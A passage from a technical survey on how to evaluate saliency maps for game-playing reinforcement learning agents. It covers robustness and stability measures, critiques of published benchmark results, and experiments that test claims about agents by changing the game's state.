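Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a map should vary where the model's behaviour differs. They keep only nearby inputs that the model assigns to the same class as the original, and divide the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, the relative change in a hidden layer, or the change in the outputs before the softmax.

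Keeping the same action isn't enough for an agent, because its preferences can shift a great deal without changing which action comes first. Small changes in the outputs aren't enough either. In the table above, no Q-value moves by more than 0.08, yet the action changes. A careful test therefore applies both conditions:

1. Take neighbours from recordings of the game, or add noise that is weak enough for the frame still to look normal to the agent.
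2. Run the agent on each neighbour. Keep it only if the agent takes the same action and no action's probability moves by more than a set tolerance. For a DQN, use each Q-value minus the average over actions, with a tolerance well below the gap between the best two.
3. Make every map for the same action, with the same random masks and the same scale.
4. Report the largest ratio, the median ratio and the share of neighbours that passed.
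5. Repeat the map of the unaltered frame with fresh random masks, to see how much it varies when nothing has changed.

If few neighbours pass, the agent itself is unstable around that frame.

The filter misses some legitimate changes. Suppose the invented agent can locate the ball from either the ball itself or its shadow, and another object briefly covers the ball. The Q-values stay the same, but the agent now depends on the shadow, whose occlusion score rises from 0 to 2. Dividing by the change in a hidden layer, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, partly accounts for this but requires access to the network's internals.

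The relative changes that Agarwal and colleagues measure are awkward to use on game frames, because the formula divides the change at each pixel by the pixel's original score or brightness, which can be 0. SARFA's map of the invented agent has three scores of 0, and many Atari frames are mostly black. They tested their measures on tables of credit, bail and income data, where this problem is less severe.

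### Image classifiers: shifted inputs and unchanged predictions

A map can also change when the picture is the same and only its encoding differs. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and made a second network with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs for every digit.

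We can do the same with one white pixel that adds 2 to the Q-value of the action "left". The pixel's value is 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second.

| Map | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference value 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference value black | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern on images of digits. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a reference value of zero gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black reference frame gave the same map, because the pixel value for black shifts with the encoding.

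The black reference frame failed, however, when the shift added to every image was a checkerboard instead of a constant. One deliberately chosen shift even made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. A shift like that is unlikely to occur by accident in an agent's input, but programs do encode frames in different ways, and a zero may mean black in one and mid-grey in another. The reference value should therefore specify a colour, not a number. The local Lipschitz estimate wouldn't reveal this problem, because it compares frames within one network.

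Small changes to the picture can also change the map while leaving the network's output almost the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added slight noise to handwritten digits and found that the maps changed, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion, while the network's confidence hardly changed. For a photograph, they found an almost invisible change that produced a very different gradient map but practically the same prediction.

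Some recent work uses "stability" differently. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), a set of marked features is stable if revealing a few more of them leaves the prediction unchanged. Hard stability requires this for every possible addition up to a given number, and soft stability measures how often it holds. The invented agent goes left when given only the ball, whichever other regions we then reveal, so the map that marks only the ball is stable in the hard sense. The paper shows maps from LIME and SHAP that overlap heavily but have very different stability rates. This test holds the frame fixed and varies how much of it the model receives, so it is closer to the tests of sufficiency than to the Lipschitz estimate.

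### Measurements on agents

Zuo and colleagues computed the local Lipschitz estimate for agents in five games and a driving simulation. These are some of their results in per cent, where lower means steadier:

| Environment | LIME | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 69.4 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 38.0 |
| Enduro | 47.9 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Seaquest | 17.3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
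| Ms. Pac-Man | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| VizDoom | 22.1 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 3.89 |
| Driving simulation | 52.7 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.14 |

The table omits RISE, whose near-perfect scores Zuo and colleagues attribute to neighbours made with its own type of perturbation.

LIME is the least steady in every environment, which agrees with the results on digits. Its superpixels are a likely reason, because a slight change in the frame can move their borders or change which ones LIME keeps. The other differences are harder to interpret. The score for Greydanus and colleagues' method is more than 170 times higher in Super Mario Bros than in Seaquest, so the environment affects the score far more than the choice between that method and SARFA does.

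VisionMask's estimate for Super Mario Bros, like its sparseness, differs between the main results (38.0) and the ablations with the default settings (62.6). That gap is as large as the effect of replacing the second network with UNet, which raised the estimate from 62.6 to 86.3. VisionMask also computes its map without running the agent, so the estimate measures how steady the second network is. The agent could change its action between two frames while the map stayed the same.

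*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of software and tests for explaining agents, includes gradient methods. It measures relative input stability, the first of the three ratios from Agarwal and colleagues, on DQN agents that play Breakout and Pong from images. Lower values are again better.

| Method | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.109 | 0.758 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.375 | 0.044 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.649 | 3.570 |
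| SARFA | 0.653 | 2.291 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.659 | 5.490 |

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values with backward passes. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the layers, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at randomly chosen points. This randomness may explain why GradientSHAP came last in both games even though it uses gradients. The two perturbation methods did worse than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP. However, the formula printed in *XRL-Bench* omits the condition that the agent must choose the same action, so some of the instability may come from the agents.

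### Training an agent to have cleaner gradients

Another approach is to change the agent. Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty during training for large gradients with respect to the input. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning*, applied the penalty only to pixels that seemed not to matter:

1. Train an agent with PPO.
2. Record frames of its play and make a blur-based perturbation map P for each one.
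3. Train a new network to imitate the original agent's action probabilities, with a penalty on its gradient map G wherever P is at or below a threshold.

The loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Pᵢ ≤ 0.1] · Gᵢ + α · D

where N is the number of pixels, the bracketed expression is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' action probabilities.

Xing and colleagues tested this in Breakout, in the driving simulator CARLA, and in a MiniGrid task where a red agent must fetch a green object from a room of 8 × 8 squares. They used 10,000, 2,500 and 1,000 perturbation maps respectively. The new agents played about as well as the originals. CARLA delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds, and a perturbation map took 0.97 seconds to compute there, so it arrived nearly twenty frames late. A gradient map took 0.0021 seconds.

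For the MiniGrid task, they added up the scores on the agent and its target, which they assumed were important, and on empty squares, which they assumed were unimportant. The last column gives the chance that an important pixel scores higher than an unimportant one. The results are averages over 10,000 frames.

| Map | Agent and target | Empty squares | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original agent | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
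| Guided backpropagation, original agent | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Blur perturbation, original agent | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Gradient, new agent | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The penalty removed all the scores on empty squares, but guided backpropagation came close without retraining. Empty squares contain no objects to outline, so an edge detector would also do well in this test.

Xing and colleagues also tested the agents against four attacks, which alter the frames to make an agent fail, and the new agents played much better than the originals. Imitation alone helped slightly, but most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty. The tests didn't measure how much the maps changed, so they don't show that the new agents' maps are steadier. The penalty should keep the gradient near zero on background pixels in frames like those used in training, but it doesn't limit the gradient on the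 ball or the paddle.

Training that rewards small gradients may also cause more saturation, so the new agent's gradient map needs its own test of faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports this caution with experiments on image classifiers trained to have better explanations. Some kinds of training made gradient maps more faithful, but they made the maps look plausible more consistently. One kind made classifiers rely less on misleading cues but also made their maps less faithful. Even if the new agent's map is faithful, it doesn't explain the original agent.

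### Consistency from one frame to the next

When a map is laid over a video of a game, viewers immediately notice flicker, some of which comes from how the map is scaled for display. In the invented agent's occlusion map, the score counter has a saliency of 3 and the ball has 2. If the program divides each frame's values by the highest value in that frame, the ball appears at 0.67. If the counter disappears for one frame, the ball appears at 1 in that frame, although its saliency is still 2. Using one scale for the whole clip prevents this.

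*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) measured the remaining changes by turning each map into a set of marked pixels and comparing successive frames. The videos contained real and faked faces, and the maps explained two networks trained to detect the fakes. One measure is the overlap, the number of pixels marked in both frames divided by the number marked in either. Another is how far the centre of the marked area moves, as a share of the frame's diagonal.

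| Network, on faked videos | Overlap | Movement of centre | "Temporal consistency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, which sees single frames | 0.82 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| VGG11, which sees motion between frames | 0.76 | 0.034 | 0.86 |

Solopova and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that VGG11's maps were more consistent over the whole video. But the printed formula averages the share of the frame that each map marks, without comparing frames. If they used that formula, the column shows only that VGG11's maps marked twice as much of the frame as Xception's. Two random maps that each mark 86 per cent of the pixels would also overlap by about 0.76, so VGG11's overlap is no evidence of consistency. Xception's overlap is some evidence of it, because random maps that mark as much as Xception's would overlap by only 0.27.

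Overlap is a poor measure for small, fast objects. If a ball 2 pixels wide moves 1 pixel sideways, maps that mark it perfectly in both frames have an overlap of 0.33, and if it moves 2 pixels, the overlap is 0. A better measure for games is the total score on each object, tracked through the clip. The ball's total should stay steady while it moves, as long as the agent's choice depends on the same things.

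Plotting the agent's action probabilities below the video helps explain sudden changes in the map. If the map and the probabilities jump together, the agent has probably reacted to something. If only the map jumps, the method may be noisy, or the agent may have switched between redundant cues. If the map still flickers when it is computed repeatedly with the game paused, the flicker comes from the method.

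Averaging the maps of neighbouring frames makes a video easier to watch, but it delays or hides real changes. With an average over the last five frames, an enemy that suddenly becomes important at first appears at only a fifth of its score. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) describes a similar drawback in video classifiers. A method that scores whole blocks of pixels across several frames gave the smoothest maps, but the blocks limited how well those maps followed changes between frames.

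*READ* (2026), a recent method for video classifiers, reports both smoothness and responsiveness. On three video datasets, its maps were more coherent across space and time than those of the other methods tested, and they followed the activity in the clip instead of repeating a fixed pattern. The paper also checks whether the highest-weighted frame falls within the part of the video that people marked as showing the activity. A constant map can't pass that check, though it would have perfect overlap. A similar test for an agent could use the moment when an enemy appears.

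There is less evidence for agents. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a second network to mark features that fit the causal relations between an agent's successive observations and its decisions. The explanation takes earlier frames into account, but a mask can fit a sequence of decisions and still flicker from frame to frame. Most studies of agents make maps for only a few frames, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, so they can't reveal flicker.

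## Choosing a map when the criteria disagree

The best map of a frame often depends on whether it is judged by faithfulness, specificity or robustness. Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. They measured faithfulness with masked accuracy, insertion and deletion; specificity with sparseness; and robustness with the local Lipschitz estimate. The tables below label this estimate "instability" because lower values mean steadier maps. Their conclusion that VisionMask is the most faithful method in almost every test holds up better than their conclusion that it "achieves the best balance between the robustness and sparseness".

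### Six methods on Super Mario Bros

All figures are per cent. Lower is better for deletion and instability, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | Masked accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Instability | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 | 20.8 | 63.3 |
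| SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 | 38.1 | 81.2 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 38.0 | 82.3 |

RISE has the steadiest maps and LIME the sparsest, but neither result is a good reason to choose that method. RISE's maps are almost uniform, so little in them could change from one frame to the next. The few areas LIME marks change a lot when the frame changes slightly. VisionMask lies between them on both measures and scores best on masked accuracy and insertion.

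### Where the pattern breaks

Results in the other environments are less clear-cut. In VizDoom and the driving simulation, SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues do far better on masked accuracy than they did on Mario.

| Method | VizDoom: accuracy | Instability | Sparseness | Driving: accuracy | Instability | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 72.1 | 22.1 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 52.7 | 80.5 |
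| RISE | 83.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 82.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 75.2 | 0.12 | 62.1 | 92.7 | 0.93 | 83.8 |
| SARFA | 76.1 | 0.55 | 66.6 | 97.6 | 0.43 | 83.0 |
| Explainer | 84.2 | 0.2 | 65.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| VisionMask | 87.8 | 3.89 | 47.8 | 98.1 | 1.14 | 84.8 |

In VizDoom, VisionMask is second worst on both instability and sparseness. Explainer, SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues all beat it on both measures. In Enduro, Explainer and the Greydanus method also beat it on both. VisionMask therefore can't have the best balance in either environment, whatever weight the reader gives each measure.

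In their ablations, Zuo and colleagues measure the balance by dividing sparseness by instability. If we apply that ratio to their main results, VisionMask doesn't come first in any of the six environments. On Mario, it scores 2.2 and the Greydanus method scores 3.0. But the ratio isn't a good measure, because rounding can change the ranking. They report VisionMask's instability in Ms. Pac-Man as 0.2, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which could put VisionMask ahead of SARFA or well behind it.

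In the driving simulation, SARFA's masked accuracy is only half a percentage point below VisionMask's, a difference of about ten of the 1,993 test frames. The insertion and deletion scores also differ little between methods. The six deletion scores range from 19.8 to 20.9 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that an agent would score if it gave its five actions equal probability. The insertion scores are only slightly higher, from 22.1 to 25.8 per cent. The agent is a DQN, and if Zuo and colleagues applied a softmax to Q-values that lie close together, the curves would be nearly flat for any map.

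### Is VisionMask more faithful?

Masked accuracy favours VisionMask, which is trained on nearly the same objective and with the same reference value. The scores from Greydanus and colleagues and from SARFA were not designed to be used as masks, and a dim map used as a mask hides even its highest-ranked pixels. Insertion and deletion avoid the problem with dim maps because they use only the order of the pixels. However, they still fill hidden pixels with the reference value used to train VisionMask, and Huber and colleagues found that such a match can determine which method scores best.

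The comparison has no random maps, but we can work out roughly how they would do. Masking pixels in one order passes through the same partly hidden frames as revealing them in the opposite order. If both tests use the same reference value and go through every pixel, a random map therefore has the same insertion and deletion area on average. A map that beats random should have a higher insertion score than deletion score. These are the differences, insertion minus deletion:

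| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 5.0 | −23.9 | 3.6 |
| RISE | 19.1 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 19.5 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | −36.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 | −24.9 | −3.5 | 3.8 |
| SARFA | −34.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −3.2 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Explainer | 25.4 | −1.1 | 16.6 | 39.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| VisionMask | 47.2 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 45.8 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

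VisionMask leads everywhere, which is the best evidence for its faithfulness. But the Mario scores of SARFA and the Greydanus method are suspicious because they are far worse than random. Reversing the order of the pixels would swap a map's insertion and deletion scores, so the reversed Greydanus maps would get 56.4 for insertion and 20.2 for deletion. That is better than Explainer on both, and slightly better than VisionMask on deletion. The maps evidently contain a lot of information about the agent, but they rank the pixels in the wrong order. The cause could be a mistake in the sign or sorting of the scores, or the mismatch between the blur used to make the maps and the background colour used to test them. Until someone finds the cause, we can conclude little about the methods themselves from the gap between 16.9 and 95.9 per cent.

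The comparison with Explainer is fairer, since Explainer also learns masks that preserve a model's output. VisionMask beats it on all three faithfulness measures in all six environments, though sometimes narrowly. In VizDoom, for example, the deletion scores are 14.2 and 14.4.

The sparseness and instability figures are less reliable. In the ablations, the default version of VisionMask scores 62.6 for instability and 62.3 for sparseness on Mario. With those figures, both Explainer and the Greydanus method would be steadier and sparser than VisionMask on Mario too. In the test of area limits, the figures are different again, at 96.0 and 79.0 for the limit that Zuo and colleagues prefer.

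A fairer comparison would hold these things fixed:

- **Visible pixels.** Show the agent the top 2, 5 and 10 per cent of each map at full strength and hide the rest, so that brightness doesn't matter.
- **Reference values.** Run every test with the game's background and again with a value that no method used to make its maps.
- **Output.** Make every map for the same output, such as the probability of the chosen action.
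- **Tuning.** Choose each method's settings on the same frames, which the final test then leaves out, and with the same amount of computation.
- **Neighbouring frames.** Take them from recordings, so that no method benefits from neighbours made with its own kind of perturbation, as RISE did.

It would also include random maps and a blank frame, and would train VisionMask and Explainer several times to show how much their scores vary between runs.

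### How often the measures themselves disagree

Even a fair comparison depends on which measures the researchers pick. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* with a benchmark called LATEC, which covers 17 saliency methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity, the paper's term for the property that sparseness measures. The researchers used nine datasets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three types of network for each kind of data. This produced 7,560 combinations and 326,790 maps, none involving videos or game agents.

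Klein and colleagues ranked the 17 methods by each measure. If the measures of one criterion agree, a method's ranks should lie close together, so they tested whether the ranks varied less than random ranks would. For occlusion and three other methods on images, the ranks did so in only about 27 per cent of cases. The test has a 10 per cent chance of finding agreement where there is none, so even that figure is likely to be too high. Occlusion, for example, came second of 17 on one measure of faithfulness and sixteenth on another.

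The measures mostly agreed on other methods. For example, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum, ranked near the bottom on most measures.

The three complexity measures agreed almost perfectly, which made Klein and colleagues suspicious. All three treat each pixel separately, so forty pixels scattered over the screen get the same score as forty that form a ball. Grad-CAM and similar methods ranked as complex, although their maps looked more localised and less noisy than most. The Gini index ignores where the pixels are, so a high sparseness score doesn't guarantee a readable map.

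Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods on each, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Zuo and colleagues say they follow LATEC closely to avoid selection bias, but use only one measure of robustness and one of sparseness.

Klein and colleagues suggest trying Expected Gradients first, which works like integrated gradients but averages over many reference images. It ranked consistently high for faithfulness and robustness, but on images it ranked last of all 17 methods on the third criterion, complexity. They advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for large, complex inputs. They found that SmoothGrad made maps less complex without making them noticeably more faithful or robust.

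It is doubtful whether this advice carries over to agents. The rankings usually held from one dataset or network to another but changed a good deal between kinds of data. On relative input stability, Expected Gradients (also called GradientSHAP) came first for images in LATEC but last for the Breakout and Pong agents in *XRL-Bench*. The two studies may have used different settings, but someone explaining an Atari agent shouldn't assume that the LATEC result applies.

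A ranking also can't show whether the best method is any good, and Klein and colleagues say they didn't try to establish this. To find out, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes an Atari console as such a system. A saliency method that gives wrong answers about the console would be hard to trust on an agent, though right answers wouldn't prove that it works on a trained network.

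Later work mostly repeats the advice to use several measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends choosing measures that differ from one another and reporting where they disagree. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that for classifiers the result also depends on whether the test records confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. An agent has no correct class, but the result similarly depends on whether the test records its Q-value or its advantage.

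### Why a single average misleads

Averaging over environments is an unreliable way to settle disagreements, because a single environment can dominate the average. Zuo and colleagues summarise their results in a chart that averages each measure over the six environments. SARFA's average instability is 11.7 and the Greydanus method's is 3.7, but nearly all of the difference comes from Mario. Over the other five environments, SARFA averages 0.30 and the Greydanus method 0.32, so SARFA is very slightly more stable.

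Averaging the five measures into one score would be worse. We can subtract deletion and instability from 100, as their chart does, so that higher is always better. In VizDoom, VisionMask then comes third with an average of 67.1, behind Explainer (70.5) and SARFA (68.6), although it is best on all three measures of faithfulness.

A map can even get a higher average than SARFA without having anything to do with the agent. A map that marks the same corner pixel on every frame never changes and is as sparse as a non-empty map can be, so it gets about 100 for each of those two measures. Even if it got zero for everything else, its average would be about 40, compared with 35.9 for SARFA on Mario.

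The harmonic mean prevents this because it is close to zero whenever any one score is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes one such score, ADCC, which combines measures of faithfulness, complexity and consistency. But the paper also presents naive maps that do well on both faithfulness and complexity. For example, on frames where the invented agent goes right, an empty map preserves the action and marks as little as possible.

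Any combined score lets a map make up for doing badly on one criterion by doing well on another. Faithfulness has to come first, because a sparse map that highlights the wrong pixels is useless.

### An order for applying the criteria

1. Choose the output to explain. For "why did the agent go left?", that is the probability of left or its advantage.
2. Run the parameter randomisation test and reject any method whose maps hardly change.
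3. Run the insertion test on the chosen output and reject any map that doesn't clearly beat random maps. Use at least two reference values, and count the frames on which the map wins as well as averaging the areas.
4. Compare the faithfulness of the remaining maps on the same output. Treat two maps as tied if the gap between them is no larger than the variation between runs.
5. Use specificity and robustness to choose among the tied maps. A sparse map is easier to read in a single picture, and a steady one is easier to follow in a video. For someone looking for faults in the agent, steadiness counts for less.

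If no map survives the third step, it is better to show none.

For the invented agent, the procedure uses the probability of choosing left as the output. A random map has an average insertion area of 0.47.

| Map | Changes when the output weights change? | Insertion area | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | Yes | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| RISE (probability of left, lowest score subtracted) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.70 |
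| Occlusion (Q-value of left) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Greydanus, actor | No | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Background only, on every frame | No | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The second step removes the last two maps. The third removes occlusion, because half of the possible orders of the four regions do at least as well. SARFA and RISE tie on faithfulness, and both score the ball far above everything else, so either is suitable. The background map ties for the highest Gini index, so anyone who had started with sparseness might have kept it.

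If the question is instead why the agent expects a return of 5 from going left, occlusion gives the better map. When insertion is scored on the Q-value, occlusion's area is 0.775, compared with 0.5 for a random map and at most 0.725 for SARFA.

The choice at the third step can be harder with real agents. In Huber and colleagues' main results, RISE beat random maps in 14 of 16 tests (four games, two outputs and two reference values), although one win was too small to count. SARFA beat them in only 8. But when the output was the advantage and the reference value was black, SARFA scored far higher than RISE (1.70 against 0.21 in Pac-Man, and 1.22 against 0.25 in Frostbite). If black has a clear meaning in the game, as it does in Pac-Man, SARFA is the better choice for explaining an action. If no reference value has a clear meaning, RISE is safer, but its maps will be weaker and harder to read.

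## Testing a claim about the agent by changing the game

A map that passes these tests marks pixels that affect the agent's output, but researchers usually want to claim more than that. In Breakout, a strong player knocks a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers of bricks, and saliency maps of trained agents can be bright at the tunnel. Such a map shows only that changing those pixels in that frame changes the output. It does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because an agent that had memorised a series of moves for a wall with a gap in exactly that place could produce the same map.

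Two versions of the invented agent show the problem. Both have the usual Q-values when the ball is on the left. The first has learned to move towards the ball, so a ball on the right adds 0, 1 and 2 to the Q-values of left, stay and right, instead of the 2, 1 and 0 that a ball on the left adds. The second has learned to go left whenever a ball is on the screen.

| Agent | Position of ball | Q-values (left, stay, right) | Action | SARFA score of ball |
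|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | Left | 5, 4, 3 | Left | 0.48 |
| Follows the ball | Right | 3, 4, 5 | Right | 0.48 |
| Goes left for any ball | Left | 5, 4, 3 | Left | 0.48 |
| Goes left for any ball | Right | 5, 4, 3 | Left | 0.48 |

We can distinguish the two agents by their actions, but not by their maps. The ball scores 0.48 in every row, even in a second map made after the ball has moved.

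### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers had tested such conclusions. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers took the marked area to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the behaviour. Only three claims came with a further experiment. The 11 papers date from 2015 to 2019, so these numbers describe early practice.

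The three exceptions are good examples to follow. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet right next to its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. They also noticed that a Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which suited the triangular formation of the aliens. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the screen. Rupprecht and co-authors generated Seaquest frames that maximised the agent's Q-value for each action. The oxygen bar was nearly empty in the frames for every action, not just in those for going up, so they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. When they let it play, it mostly died of suffocation.

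Many of the other claims would be hard to test as written. According to one, a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever show that to be false. A narrower claim would be testable, for example that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies. They recommend a fixed pattern:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B

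X is a set of things on the screen, R is what the network has learned to represent, and B is something the agent does over many frames. For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel. A saliency map is evidence only about X. To use the pattern, a researcher has to state R and B precisely enough that an experiment could contradict them.

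### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game's program stores the game's state, such as the position of the ball and which bricks are left. The program draws a frame from that state, the network computes an action from the frame, and the action changes the state. A perturbation method alters the frame after the program has drawn it, which can produce the unnatural frames described earlier.

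If we change the game's state instead of the image, the game draws the new frame and its rules still apply. If we move a brick, for example, the ball bounces off it in its new position, which wouldn't happen if we had only painted the brick there. We can also let the agent keep playing and see what it does, whereas masking a single frame shows only how the agent's outputs change at that moment.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under test. For example, reflecting the wall from left to right moves the tunnel but does not remove it. A "fat-hand" change also alters something else that matters. For instance, moving the player to test its reaction to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others.

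Changing the game's state can still produce a frame unlike any the agent saw in training. A wall of bricks shifted a few pixels sideways follows the game's drawing rules, but an agent trained on ordinary Breakout has never seen a wall in that position. If the agent then plays badly, the unfamiliar frame may be the reason.

For their three case studies, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the researcher set the position of every object. They trained one A2C agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

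### Moving the Breakout bricks

If the Breakout agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways by different distances. Saliency at the tunnel became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. It also did not follow the tunnel when they reflected the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. The formation of the tunnel therefore did not simply cause the rise in saliency there.

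This counts against the idea that the network detects tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show whether the agent aims at them, because the case study measured only saliency, not where the ball went. The prediction was also stricter than the claim, because an agent that aims at tunnels might need to know a tunnel's position only when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Its saliency could therefore legitimately change when the ball and the paddle move.

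### Altering the displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages and avoid enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so an agent that has memorised a route could use the score to tell how far along it is. The claim was therefore that the agent uses the score as a guide and follows similar paths in each game.

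Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. All four interventions changed the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early, and some lowered it more than others. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the normal game. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. For the blur method, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.02.

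The paper describes all but one of the object saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither the description nor the p-values mean much, because successive steps of a game aren't independent observations. It matters more that the correlations are small.

The maps correctly marked the score as important, since altering it changed how the agent played. But saliency was nearly identical for changes that had very different effects, so a reader of the maps could not have predicted which change would do the most harm. The experiment also does not show what the agent uses the score for. It may use the score to tell where it is on the route, or an unusual number in that corner may simply disrupt the network. Training an agent that never sees the score, as Zahavy and co-authors had suggested for Breakout in 2016, would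 show whether it needs the number.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones when Atrey and colleagues watched the maps. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. To test this, they recorded the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again.

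The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency. If near enemies are more salient, it should be negative.

| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
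| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The paper prints −0.298 for the second enemy's object saliency. The table above uses −0.0298 instead, because only that value fits the paper's p-value of 0.35 over 1,000 frames.

In normal play, the blur maps showed a weak negative correlation for all five enemies, so the paper's claim of no correlation for any method is too strong. The correlation disappeared for four of the five when the researchers moved the enemies. Something else that usually accompanies a nearby enemy, such as a particular stretch of the route, may have raised the saliency. For gradient maps, the table for moved enemies contains only zeros, even for the p-values, which looks more like a failed calculation than evidence of no effect.

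Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. They based this on only two agents, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the number. A map can suggest a claim about what an agent has learned, but testing that claim takes an experiment.

### Saliency summed over objects and tracked through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2025 and since revised, Beylier and colleagues tried to make maps more useful by building such experiments into the method. They first replace the picture with a few numbers. Someone labels which pixels belong to each object, and the program adds up the saliency S on each object o and averages it over N frames:

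h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₚ Sₚ(x)

The inner sum is over the pixels p of the object, and the outer sum is over the frames x. The invented agent's occlusion map sums to 5 on its one frame, so the ball gets 40 per cent of the total and the score counter gets 60 per cent. The paper calls these shares "attention", although the agents have no attention layer.

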